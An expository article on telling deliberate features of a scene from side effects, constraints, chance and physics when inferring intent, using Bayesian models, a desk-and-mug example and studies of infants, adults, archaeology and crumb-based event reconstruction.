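# Telling Deliberate Features from Accidental Ones When Inferring Human Intent

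## How a feature of a scene can come about

Inferring intent from a scene means working out what people want from the state in which they have left a room, a desk or a codebase. Psychologists, economists and roboticists all study versions of this problem, which matters in practice for household robots and AI agents that edit software because both start work in places that people have already arranged. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper on how robots can learn from human behaviour, give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Someone has to line shoes up, so their position is evidence that somebody cares about it. Many other features of the same hallway are poor evidence of what anyone wants, such as dust that has settled on the shelf or an umbrella that stands in the corner because the door would hit it anywhere else.

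A mug standing on loose papers near a window is hard to interpret because it looks the same however it got there. Its owner may have put it there to hold the papers down, put it down without caring where, or had no other free spot because books filled the rest of the desk.

### Kinds of cause

A feature is any describable property of an observed situation, such as "the mug is on the papers". A feature is deliberate if it is there because someone wanted it, as an end or as a means, and acted to produce or keep it. If the mug is being used as a paperweight, this feature is deliberate as a means, since the owner cares about the papers.

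A side effect is a feature that someone's action caused but they did not aim at. The owner who put the mug down anywhere wanted free hands, and the papers happened to end up under it. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff distinguishes side effects from intended effects by whether the action at least partly fails when the effect doesn't come about. An intended effect is part of the agent's reason for acting, so the action does fail without it. Someone who crosses a snow-covered lawn knows that they will mark the snow, but the walk would have gone just as well if the snow had stayed smooth. Similarly, if a gust pulls the papers out from under the mug, the owner has failed only if they wanted a paperweight, not if they just wanted to put down a drink.

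A constraint is a limit on what a person could do, know or notice, and it shapes the outcome whatever the person prefers. The full desk is a constraint, and so is not noticing that the window was open.

Chance accounts for details such as the mug standing two centimetres further left than it might have. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, separates chance, which the environment imposes on an agent, from choice, where the agent could have taken a different option. Physics accounts for other features, as when weight and friction keep the mug where it is. Physics can also produce a pattern that looks deliberate. If the wind has swept every uncovered sheet onto the floor, the only papers left on the desk are those with something on top of them.

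These causes often act together. Suppose the owner puts the mug on the papers because that is the only clear patch, notices that the papers have stopped fluttering, and leaves it there. The mug is there first because of a constraint and then because of a preference, and the coffee ring on the top sheet is a side effect. Even a wholly deliberate placement tends to have more than one reason. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) had 63 people drag household objects into place in on-screen kitchens and living rooms and then rate their reasons. The ratings supported four distinct considerations, all of which a mug next to the kettle can satisfy: whether the object fits the space, whether things in frequent use are easy to reach, whether related things stand together, and whether other people would expect to find the object there.

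A feature can also be deliberate without anyone having stopped to think about it. Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, drew on videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, and argued that people constantly rearrange their workplaces to make the next step easier, whether or not they are aware of it. Short-order cooks left a knife beside the ingredient they would need it for next. Kirsh puts a roll of film by the doorway to remind himself to have it developed, though it would look mislaid to a visitor. An untidy or odd position is therefore weak evidence of accident. Tidiness is also weak evidence of intent until one knows what wind, gravity and habit would have produced on their own.

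### From preferences to a scene

Most methods for sorting these causes share one picture of how a scene arises. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, describe the version that people seem to carry in their heads: beliefs and desires lead to actions, and actions leave physical traces. The formal version adds two things. One is the choice set, meaning the options that were actually open to the person and that they considered when they acted. The other is the dynamics, the rules by which the situation changes with or without human action. Preferences and a choice set produce actions; actions, dynamics and chance produce the scene. With r for the preferences, C for the choice set and a for an action,

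P(scene | r, C) = sum over all actions a of P(a | r, C) × P(scene | a)

where P(x | y) is the probability of x given y. The first factor on the right is about people, the second about physics and luck. For a mug, the second factor is simple, because mugs stay where people put them. For papers on the floor under an open window it does most of the work. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, who built a program that learns preferences from a single observed state, point out that without knowledge of the dynamics it is hard to tell whether people created a feature at all.

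The preferences usually take the form of a reward function, a numerical description of what a person wants that gives each state or outcome a score. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It needs some rule connecting scores to actions, and since people do not always pick the option they like best, the usual rule leaves room for error. In the noisily rational model (or Boltzmann-rational model), the probability of choosing option c is

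P(c | r, C) = exp(b r(c)) / sum over c′ in C of exp(b r(c′))

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, and the number b sets how reliably they do so. At b = 0, the person chooses at random. As b grows, the probability of choosing anything but the best option shrinks towards zero.

Pitis calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, that economists arrived at the same formula from a different starting point. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, and the choice only looks random because the observer cannot see everything that made it best. Both interpretations fit the same data, but they suggest different actions for a robot that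 finds a mug in an odd place. The robot can move the mug if the owner left it there by mistake, but should leave it alone if the owner had a reason the robot cannot see.

In an invented example, the desk has 20 free spots, one of which is the papers. If the owner wants the papers held, the papers score 1 and every other spot scores 0. The mug then lands on the papers with probability 0.28 when b = 2, and 0.9 when b is about 5.1. If the owner does not care, every spot scores the same and the probability is 1 in 20, or 0.05, whatever b is. If the desk is full and the papers are the only spot left, the choice set has one member. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal and the probability is 1 for any reward function, so the choice carries no information about what the person wants.

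Observers can seldom see the choice set. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to assume it may assume wrongly and so infer rewards less accurately. The result also depends on how the options are counted. The formula treats options as unrelated to one another, and Pitis notes that this assumption fails when some are similar or redundant. For example, if a modeller divides the empty part of the desk into 38 spots instead of 19 and still counts the papers as one, the calculated chance that a carelessly placed mug lands on the papers falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 39, although nothing about the desk or its owner has changed.

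### The mug in numbers

Bayes' rule lets us reason from the scene back to its causes. Each explanation has a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the mug. The likelihood is the probability that the mug would be on the papers if that explanation were true. The posterior, the explanation's probability after seeing the mug, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the explanations. The priors below are invented, like the numbers above, and the likelihoods are the 0.9, 0.05 and 1 just worked out.

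| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if the rest of the desk is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperweight | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Put down anywhere, 20 free spots | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Only free spot | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0 |

Careless placement was at first by far the most probable explanation, but its probability drops to 0.17 because a careless owner would have put the mug somewhere else 19 times in 20. The probability of the paperweight explanation rises from 0.1 to 0.39. The full desk is still more probable, because it would have left only that spot for the mug, whatever the owner preferred. These results depend on the assumption that an owner who wants a paperweight will nearly always act on it. With b = 2, the likelihood under the paperweight explanation is 0.28, and its probability is then only 0.17,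 compared with about 0.60 for the full desk.

Now the observer looks at the rest of the desk and finds it clear. If it was also clear when the owner put the mug down, the observer can rule out the full-desk explanation. The two remaining explanations stay in the ratio 0.09 to 0.04, so the probability of the paperweight explanation rises to about 0.69. This change comes only from learning about the desk, not about the mug or the owner's attitude towards paper.

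Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, call this kind of rise augmentation. In the better-known reverse, explaining away, support for one cause drops when another sufficient cause of the same feature becomes known. In their example, a traveller has a fever that three kinds of mosquito can transmit. If a test confirms a bite from one kind, bites from the other two become less probable. If the test rules out that bite, the other two become more probable.

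At the desk, explaining away happens if the observer finds that books had filled every other spot. The owner may still have wanted the papers held down (the table treats the explanations as exclusive for simplicity). But the mug would have ended up there regardless, so its position is no longer evidence for the wish. If owners of full desks want paperweights as often as everyone else, the probability of the wish returns to its value under the priors, 0.1 against 0.8, or about 0.11. But people with crowded desks may well have more loose paper to hold down, and Cruz and colleagues note that when two causes tend to occur together, explaining away weakens and can even reverse.

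People make this adjustment in the right direction but often too weakly. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 undergraduates on problems where either of two causes could produce the same effect. They measured the adjustment as belief in one cause when the other is absent, minus belief in it when the other is present. The students averaged about 0.1, and most of the models scored well above that. The invented desk would give 0.69 − 0.11 = 0.58, but the test problems stated no probabilities, so they had no single correct score. Most of the models also gave less weight than the students did to unmentioned causes. That would be a fault at a real desk, where a colleague may have moved the mug. The posteriors in the table add up to 1 only because it assumes that its three explanations are the only ones.

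### What more data can and cannot settle

More observation would reduce some of this uncertainty. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Otherwise, two or more answers fit the data equally well, however much of it there is. For example, if the papers are the only free spot on a desk every morning, the owner will put the mug on them whether or not they want a paperweight. A thousand such mornings would not help distinguish the two explanations, so a single morning when the rest of the desk is clear would be more informative than all of them.

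Rawat and Rust ask whether only one set of preferences and beliefs could explain a person's behaviour. Without further assumptions, more than one could. This is partly because b and the rewards appear only multiplied together in the noisily rational formula, so doubling every reward and halving b leaves every probability the same. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out something that affected a choice, the reward it learns can reflect constraints and beliefs as well as preferences. For example, a model that leaves out how full a desk was can wrongly infer that its owner likes putting mugs on paper.

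### Errors in both directions

One mistake is to undo what somebody arranged, as when a tidying robot takes the mug that was holding down some papers to the sink and the papers blow across the room. The opposite mistake is to preserve or repeat what nobody wanted, as when the robot decides that mugs belong on paper and puts one on every pile in the office. Both mistakes also happen in software. Suppose a company's database stores customer identifiers as numbers. If a programmer chose numbers because another system sorts by them, an agent that converts them to text will break that system. If numbers were just the default when someone created the table, an agent that treats that as a rule will store the next batch of codes as numbers too, and strip the leading zeros from codes that need them.

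Which mistake is worse depends on what the system is about to do. Suppose scattered papers would be ten times as bad for the owner as a mug left standing for no reason. The robot should then clear the mug away only if the probability that it is a paperweight is below 1 in 11, and both 0.39 and 0.69 are far above that. Neither figure is a good reason to start putting mugs on other people's papers, where a wrong guess does damage and holding back does little harm. Telling the robot to leave everything as it found it would not solve the problem. Shah and colleagues observe that methods that penalise every side effect also block changes people want, and this rule, followed strictly, would likewise stop the robot from washing a mug.

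## Comparing human action with chance and physics as explanations

Before asking why someone arranged a thing in a certain way, an observer has to work out whether anyone arranged it at all. The basic test compares how probable the feature would be if a person had acted with how probable it would be if nobody had:

likelihood ratio = P(feature | a person acted) / P(feature | nobody acted)

A ratio above 1 favours human action, a ratio below 1 favours chance or physics, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person acted, given the feature, equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

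Suppose three pens lie on a desk, the second and third within five degrees of the first. If they came to rest at random angles, each of those two had a 10 in 180 chance of lying that close, and the probability of both doing so is 1 in 324. If people who put down three pens line them up one time in ten, the alignment is about 32 times as likely when a person put the pens down as when they landed at random. But suppose a light pen cup is lying on its side next to them, under an open window. Pens that slide out of a cup together often end up parallel, say half the time. The ratio of the probability under a person to the probability under a spill is then 0.2, so the same alignment is evidence that the pens spilled rather than that a person placed them.

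### Why improbability is not enough

Chance would rarely produce any particular arrangement, so a low probability under chance, the bottom half of the ratio, is not enough to show that a person made it. Three scattered pens might lie at 13, 77 and 142 degrees, measured to the nearest degree. The probability of those exact angles under chance is about 1 in 5.8 million, the same as for three pens that all lie at 90 degrees. The scattered pens are not evidence of a person, because a person would be no more likely than chance to produce those angles.

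Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, consider four people at a party who were all born on 3 August. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the probability of this is 1 in 17,748,900,625, the same as for any other list of four dates. They argue that the matching dates are striking because they would be much more probable under some other explanation, such as the host inviting people by birthday. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the causal theory one currently favours, but not necessarily enough to overcome the alternative's initial improbability.

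The prior odds therefore matter as much as the ratio. In one of their experiments, students read a story about either 100 coin tosses in front of a supposed psychic or 100 baby rats whose mothers had received a drug that might affect the sex of their young. Both stories used the same numbers, but students needed a much more lopsided count to believe in the psychic than in the drug. They found 87 heads about as convincing as 63 male rats.

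Two cases from London show that a apparent cluster can have a cause or arise by chance. In 1854, the physician John Snow found that cholera deaths in Soho clustered around one water pump, which supported his unpopular theory that the disease spread through water. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. R. D. Clarke, who worked for an insurance company, later divided part of south London into small squares and counted the 537 bombs that had hit them. The counts matched what a random scatter would give. Random scatters contain clusters, so a robot that finds three toys close together on a playroom floor has little reason to think that a child grouped them.

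### Inferring design by elimination

Some methods deliberately leave out the top half of the ratio. The best known is the "explanatory filter" that William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, set out in *The Design Inference* (1998). Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this claim. But Dembski presents the filter as a general method, and argues that detectives and archaeologists already reason this way.

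An observer who uses the filter considers explanations in a fixed order. If a law of nature made the event highly probable, the observer credits the law. If not, and chance would produce such an event reasonably often, the observer credits chance. Dembski agrees that improbable things happen all the time, so a very improbable event must also be "specified" before the observer infers design. A specified event fits a pattern that someone could describe without knowing the outcome.

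Dembski's main example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who drew lots to decide which party came first on the ballot. Democrats came first in 40 of 41 draws. If the draws were fair, the probability of a result at least that favourable to them would be about 1 in 52 billion. The pattern is also easy to describe in advance, because anyone would expect it of a clerk who cheated for his own party.

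In *How Not to Detect Design*, Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999) objected that ruling out chance does not by itself support design. An observation that is improbable under chance might be even more improbable under design, and we can't compare the two without saying what the designer would probably have done. For example, a clerk who secretly made the parties take turns would also be acting by design, but he would never produce 40 Democratic wins in 41 draws.

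Dembski argues that inferring design needs no such probability. In his book he defines design as what remains once law and chance are ruled out, and argues separately that intelligent agents reliably turn out to be behind it. He thinks people can recognise an artefact without knowing what its maker wanted. In *No Free Lunch* (2002) he added that comparing likelihoods depends on specification anyway. Caputo's record is suspicious because Democrats kept coming first, whatever the exact order of the 41 results, and someone has to pick out that pattern before comparing how likely it is under each explanation.

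Dembski is right that somebody has to think of the alternative, but once they have, they can compare likelihoods using the exact sequence of results. Under fair draws, the probability of that sequence is 1 in 2.2 trillion. The alternative is that Caputo's method favoured one party to an unknown degree, with every chance of a Democratic win from 0 to 1 treated as equally plausible beforehand. The average probability of the same sequence is then 1 in 1,722, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.3 billion in favour of the alternative. This alternative was not tailored to the result, because the average also includes clerks who cheat for the Republicans.

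In practice, elimination also leads a robot to attribute to people whatever its physics model fails to predict. If the robot does not know that a floor slopes slightly, marbles that have rolled into one corner will look as if someone put them there.

### Order as a sign of people

People seem to connect order with agents from an early age. In *Early Understandings of the Link Between Agents and Order*, Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) showed babies videos of a ball rolling towards some blocks behind a screen. When the screen dropped, the blocks had gone from jumbled to sorted, or from sorted to jumbled. The researchers measured how long the babies looked, since babies tend to look longer at unexpected events. When the ball was ordinary, 12-month-olds looked longer if it seemed to have sorted the blocks. When it had eyes and moved by itself, they looked equally long at both outcomes. Seven-month-olds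 showed no consistent difference. A second experiment comparing a mechanical claw with a human hand gave similar results.

Ma and Xu found the link in slightly younger babies in *Preverbal Infants Infer Intentional Agents From the Perception of Regularity* (2013). Bower reported on the experiments in *Babies see human hand behind ordered events* when Ma presented them at a conference. Babies aged nine to ten months first saw that a claw and an adult's hand could each pick up yellow and red ping-pong balls. In each of 12 trials, they then watched nine balls roll one at a time into a transparent tube, without seeing what had released them. The balls came either in a regular pattern, such as three yellow, three red and three yellow, or in a random order. The researchers then revealed either the claw or the hand. The babies looked much longer at the claw than at the hand after a regular pattern.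 After a random order they looked slightly longer at the hand, but the difference was too small to suggest a firm expectation.

Participants in both studies treated order as evidence against an inanimate cause, but they did not take disorder to rule out a person. This fits the likelihood ratio. Objects and natural forces seldom tidy anything, whereas people both tidy up and make a mess, so a messy room is weak evidence that nobody has been in it.

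Adults make the same connection in a more graded way. In *Inferring Intentional Agents From Violation of Randomness*, Meng, Griffiths and Xu (2017) used all 256 possible eight-symbol strings made from two symbols. They told 40 people that the strings were radio signals and asked whether a stranded astronaut or a natural phenomenon had produced each one. Another 34 people judged whether each string came from a random process. The less random a string looked to the second group, the more the first group tended to attribute it to the astronaut, with a correlation of 0.84.

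That experiment compared human action with chance but hardly with physics. According to the instructions, natural phenomena produced both symbols equally often, so the alternative to an astronaut was in effect a series of coin tosses. Real natural sources can be very regular. A spinning star, for example, can emit pulses at fixed intervals, and some participants may have had such sources in mind. In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues asked 105 other people to compose the signal they would send if stranded, and 20 chose strict alternation between the two symbols. Only about 40% of the judges in the first experiment had thought that signal was human, slightly below the average for all 256 strings.

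### When physics produces the order

Physics was a serious competitor in an experiment by Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*. They showed 60 people online an animated staircase that worked as a xylophone, with a different note for each of its five stairs. A curtain then hid the staircase and five notes played. The participants judged whether a billiard ball or a cartoon character called Fred had been behind the curtain, on a scale from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred). There were two staircases. On one, the notes were in order, so a ball rolling down would play a descending scale. On the other they were out of order, so a ball would play a jumble. The average ratings were:

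| Notes played | Stairs in order | Stairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

When the stairs were in order, participants attributed the descending scale to the ball and the jumble to Fred. The ball rolling down the ordered stairs accounted for the scale, so its order was not evidence of a person. Schachner and Kim also tested whether order alone made participants more likely to credit Fred. A ball rolling down the ordered stairs could produce neither an ascending scale nor a jumble, so if order alone mattered, the ascending scale should have scored higher. It scored lower, although the difference was not statistically significant.

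The likelihood ratio predicts the reversal. On the ordered stairs, a ball is certain to play a descending scale. Fred could play the five notes once each in 120 different orders, so if he were equally likely to choose any of them, the scale would be 120 times as probable with the ball as with him. The participants favoured the ball less strongly than that, perhaps because they thought someone on a musical staircase might well choose to play a scale.

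The experimenters had told the participants the only two possible explanations. Outside a laboratory, people may not know that a physical cause exists, and Schachner and Kim expect them to see agents too readily in such cases. They give the example of people who do not fully understand natural selection, who tend to attribute the order in living things to a creator. The robot with the sloping floor would make the same kind of mistake.

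One remedy is a better model of physics. In *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021) built a program that uses a physics engine, software that simulates how objects move and collide, to estimate how likely a scene would be to arise naturally, and infers from that estimate whether an agent was involved. Comparing the program with human judgements suggested that people respond to the physical process behind a scene as well as to how it looks. This estimate may be enough for a stack of rocks in the woods, since hardly anything except a person stacks rocks, but it would not be enough where something else that produces tidy arrangements, such as a machine, could have been the cause.

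In those cases it helps to know how people's work differs from a machine's. People's hands slip and their attention wanders, so when someone builds a tower of blocks, a few are usually crooked. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which people spotted towers with small human-like errors faster and more accurately than perfectly aligned towers. In other work they review, people were more likely to think an overly perfect object came from a factory.

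Which features point to a person therefore depends on what else could have produced them. The tower's near-straightness is strong evidence of a person rather than wind or gravity, while its small errors suggest a person rather than a machine. Perfectly aligned columns in source code may come from a formatting program, whereas a column that is one space out suggests that somebody lined it up by hand. But nobody wanted these errors, so a robot that rebuilds the tower should not copy the crooked blocks, even though they are evidence that a person built it.

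### Goals and mechanisms

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of comparison into a general method for deciding whether to describe something as an agent. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that an observer can predict behaviour either from a mechanism or from what the thing seems to want. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a thrown stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the curve unexplained. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. A neural network that plays the board game Go well is much easier to describe as wanting to win than as a long list of numerical weights.

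The method calculates the probability of the observed behaviour in two ways. One is an average over many possible "devices", each of which is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The other is an average over possible agents, each of which pursues some goal but sometimes takes a wrong step. If D is the average for devices and A the average for agents, and the two kinds of description are equally probable beforehand, then

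P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle chose each move based on its previous move and the contents of the cell in front of it. Under the agent description, it was trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent description. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times more probable under the device description. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but this still counted as an agent's behaviour because the balloon was so hard to reach.

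The best explanation can change completely when the list of possible explanations changes. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the method allowed each agent only one goal, this path was about a trillion times more probable under the device description. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, it was about 700 trillion times more probable under the agent description. People also change their minds and get interrupted, so a half-tidied room could look aimless to an observer who expects a single plan. In another run, the triangle moved at random, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device because the only other option was an agent.

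### A flute and some flakes

Orseau and colleagues could see every move the triangle made, but archaeologists have to compare explanations using only what is left in the ground. In 2008, excavators in the Hohle Fels cave in southern Germany found a vulture's wing bone with a V-shaped notch at one end and a row of evenly rounded holes. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner recount that a replica played recognisable notes, which suggested that the bone, about 40,000 years old, was a flute. Animals can also make holes in bones with their teeth, but they would be very unlikely to produce both round holes that fingers could cover and a notch to blow across. We would expect someone making a flute to produce all of these features.

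Sharp stone flakes once seemed similarly good evidence. A well-aimed blow near the edge of a suitable stone splits off a flake with a smooth, curved surface, which archaeologists call a conchoidal fracture. Such fractures can occur naturally, but archaeologists generally took sharp-edged conchoidal flakes, especially several from the same stone, as a sign that early humans or their relatives had made tools on purpose.

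A stone flake that looks deliberately made may be a by-product of another activity. In *Wild Monkeys Flake Stone Tools*, Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016) described wild capuchins in Brazil that pound stones against other stones and sometimes lick the resulting dust. The pounding also breaks off sharp conchoidal flakes that resemble deliberately made ones, but the researchers never saw the monkeys cut anything with them. In *Wild Macaques Challenge the Origin of Intentional Tool Production*, Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues (2023) described macaques in Thailand that produce flakes by accident when they crack nuts with stones. These flakes fell within the range of those from early human sites between 3.3 and 1.56 million years old. The researchers concluded that if nobody had seen the monkeys at work, archaeologists would probably have identified the flakes as intentionally made.

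These findings show that archaeologists had underestimated how often such flakes appear without a toolmaker, so a sharp conchoidal flake is no longer enough to establish that someone meant to make a tool. They do not show that the early human flakes were accidents. Better evidence would be traces that toolmakers leave and nut-crackers do not, such as cut marks on nearby animal bones, wear on the flake's edge from cutting, or signs that one blow prepared the stone for the next.

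The flakes are also a difficult case for Dembski's filter. Rivers and rockfalls seldom produce whole collections of them, and archaeologists had described the pattern long before anyone studied these monkeys. An observer who ruled out law and chance would therefore infer design. The observer would be right that an agent had acted with a purpose, but the macaques wanted the nuts, and the flakes were a side effect.

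Deliberately made objects also have features their makers did not choose. The maker of the flute chose where to put the holes, but the slight curve of the bone came from the vulture, and any scratch may have come from a slip of the hand. The evidence that a person made the flute is equally strong whether or not that person cared about the curve or the scratch. Separating the chosen features from the others takes a more detailed account of what the maker did. The purpose of event reconstruction, the inference from a scene to the actions that produced it, is to provide that account.

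## Reading actions and effort from the traces people leave

Cookie crumbs on a floor are an unwanted side effect of eating on the move, but they can help show what the person who dropped them wanted. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed people maps of simple rooms. Each room was a seven-by-seven grid with up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners and sometimes a few walls. It also contained a pile of crumbs that someone had dropped on the way from a door to a goal. Participants judged which door the person had used and which goal they were heading for.

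### From crumbs to goals

Lopez-Brau and colleagues propose that people answer such questions by working out which paths the person could have taken. Their model uses the earlier formula for how a scene arises, with whole paths in place of single actions:

P(scene | door, goal) = sum over all paths of P(scene | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The model assumes that people walk efficiently and are equally likely to drop the crumbs on any square of their path. P(path | door, goal) is therefore the same for equally short routes and almost zero for detours. For a path of n squares, P(scene | path) is 1/n if the path crosses the crumbs and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each combination of door and goal.

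Suppose someone came in through a kitchen's only door, heading for either the fridge or the sink, and dropped crumbs on the way. The only short route to the fridge is 5 squares long and crosses the square with the crumbs. Two equally short routes lead to the sink, each 10 squares long, and only one crosses that square. If the person chose randomly between equally short routes and was equally likely to drop crumbs on any square along the way, the probability of finding them there is 1 × 1/5 = 0.2 for the fridge and 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05 for the sink. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the fridge now has a probability of 0.8, because someone going to the sink could have dropped the crumbs in many more places.

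In the first experiment, 40 people in the United States rated the possible doors and goals in 23 rooms. Their average ratings correlated at 0.94 with the model's probabilities. People were also unsure where the model's probabilities were divided, for example in a room where the crumbs identified the door but fit two of the goals. A simpler model, which used only the number of doors and the distances between crumbs, doors and goals, correlated with the ratings at only 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to participants' answers for the other rooms.

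A second group of 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. On average, these paths were about 17,000 times as probable under the model as under random wandering. Random wandering is a weak baseline, so comparing the two groups is more informative. The proportions of drawn paths that started at each door and ended at each goal correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings. We would expect this if the first group had also been imagining paths, but it does not prove that they were.

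In a third experiment, each of 15 rooms had two piles of crumbs, and 40 more people judged whether one person or two had been there. The correlation between their judgments and the model's fell to 0.76, and the correlation with the simpler model's fell to 0.19. Participants differed most from the model when one answer was only somewhat more probable than the other.

All three experiments made the task easier than it would be in a real kitchen. Participants knew that someone had been in the room and, in the first experiment, that the person had gone straight to one of three goals. In a real kitchen, people may head for the fridge, remember the dishes and turn round. Still, a cleaning robot could learn from crumbs that the owner often goes to the fridge before sweeping the crumbs up.

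Adding up paths takes a lot of computing if a program simulates walks from the door and discards every walk that misses the crumbs. The crumb model needed over 300,000 simulated paths for each goal, according to Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*. They worked on a closely related problem, in which the observer sees a character partway to an unknown goal, and their program needed only 10. It starts from the character's current position and traces possible routes backwards, much as graphics software follows light from the camera back to the lamps. (The program that Shah and colleagues built also considers possible pasts, but to learn a reward function.)

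Chandra and colleagues also tested their program on rooms with locked doors. When a character stands next to a green key, both people and the program infer that the character wants a blue gem, which it cannot reach without the key. An observer who considered only the nearest object would conclude that the character wanted the key for its own sake.

### Missing and fading traces

Many actions leave nothing that an ordinary camera can record. A chair looks the same whether or not someone has just been sitting in it, but a warm patch stays on it for a while, and skin oils or sunscreen show up under ultraviolet light. Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Reversed Imaging*, used such traces to recover some of a scene's recent history. They recorded 100 scenes in which people sat down, touched things, moved objects or spilled liquids, and kept filming for three minutes afterwards. One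 AI model then named the most likely recent event, and another drew the scene as it would have looked earlier. Combining the different kinds of images worked better than using any one alone.

Such traces show when something happened as well as what happened, which can help in inferring intent. A warm mug on a pile of papers probably belongs to someone who is coming back to drink from it. A cold one could have been there for a week, and its owner has had more chances to move it. But the mug's temperature does not show whether its owner wanted it to hold the papers down.

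The absence of a trace is evidence only if the action would have left one. Someone who lifts an upside-down cup full of rice and puts it back will probably leave some grains around it, but if the cup holds a few large stones, they can do the same without leaving any sign. Lopez-Brau and colleagues describe work by Jacobs and others showing that young children take this difference into account when they work out what someone did.

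Traces can also show what a person knew. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *The Signature of All Things*, found that four- to six-year-olds can infer this from still pictures. In an example from Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, a child who sees a dresser with some drawers open and others closed can judge whether someone was searching and how sure they were of where to look. The crumb model could not do this, because it assumes that people know the room perfectly. This inference is useful for a tidying robot. If someone opened drawers because they didn't know where to look, the robot can close them once the search is over.

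People may not always reconstruct actions to reach a conclusion. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that someone who sees a messy room can call its owner disorganised without picturing how each sock got to the floor. That may be enough for a rough impression of character, but it would not help a robot decide which things on the floor to leave alone.

### When two people make the same thing

A feature that appears in several places looks more deliberate than one that appears once, though how much more depends on whether its makers arrived at it independently. In *Intuitive archeology*, Schachner, Brady and colleagues (2018) showed 48 students pairs of toy train tracks that ran between the same two points on a grid. The two tracks in each pair had different builders, and the students judged whether the builders had copied or worked independently.

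The researchers' model compares how probable the second track would be under each explanation. Suppose one builder in ten copies, and a copier reproduces the track nine times in ten. If half of all independent builders would choose the direct route, the probability of copying is only 0.17 when two direct tracks match. If one independent builder in a thousand would choose a certain winding route, the probability is 0.99 when two tracks match along it. The direct route is another example of explaining away, because the wish for a short track accounts for the match and so makes copying less likely.

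The students reasoned in a similar way. When two tracks were identical, they inferred copying 84% of the time for the least efficient tracks but only 32% of the time for the most efficient. The researchers then added a barrier that made one winding track the shortest possible, without changing the track itself, and the proportion of students who inferred copying fell from 83% to 56%. For identical direct tracks, the proportion was 46% if the builders were just having fun and 8% if they were trying to make the route as quick as possible. Across the main trials, the model accounted for 93% of the variation in the answers, compared with 69% for a model based only on how alike the tracks looked.

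If the same roundabout workaround appears in three files of a codebase, someone probably copied it, so the files are not independent evidence that programmers wanted it. If three files share an obvious, efficient solution, programmers may well have reached it separately. That is better evidence of a common goal, such as speed, but weak evidence that anyone cared about the details, since there may have been few other sensible ways to do the task.

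### Objects that people place as signals

People sometimes leave an object somewhere expecting others to work out how it got there. A hat on a chair keeps the seat free only if people who see it realise that someone left it on purpose. In the doctoral thesis *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, Lopez-Brau (2023) reports experiments conducted with Jara-Ettinger on objects like this, which are slightly in the way but easy to move.

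Their model has two people who never meet. The first can put boulders in front of a door, and the second arrives later and chooses between that door and another. If the second person sees boulders only as obstacles, the first has to stack enough to outweigh any wish to use the door. But one boulder is enough if the second person will ask why it is there and is inclined to cooperate.

The researchers tested the model by showing 80 people maps of farms on which a farmer had placed one, two or three boulders to keep hikers away from some pomegranates. Participants judged how much the farmer thought hikers liked pomegranates. Those who learned that hikers would recognise the boulders as the farmer's work also judged how cooperative the farmer thought hikers were. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with these judgements. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the researchers removed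 the hikers' inconvenience from the model, but only to 0.91 when they removed the farmer's effort, so the hikers' inconvenience mattered much more to the model's fit.

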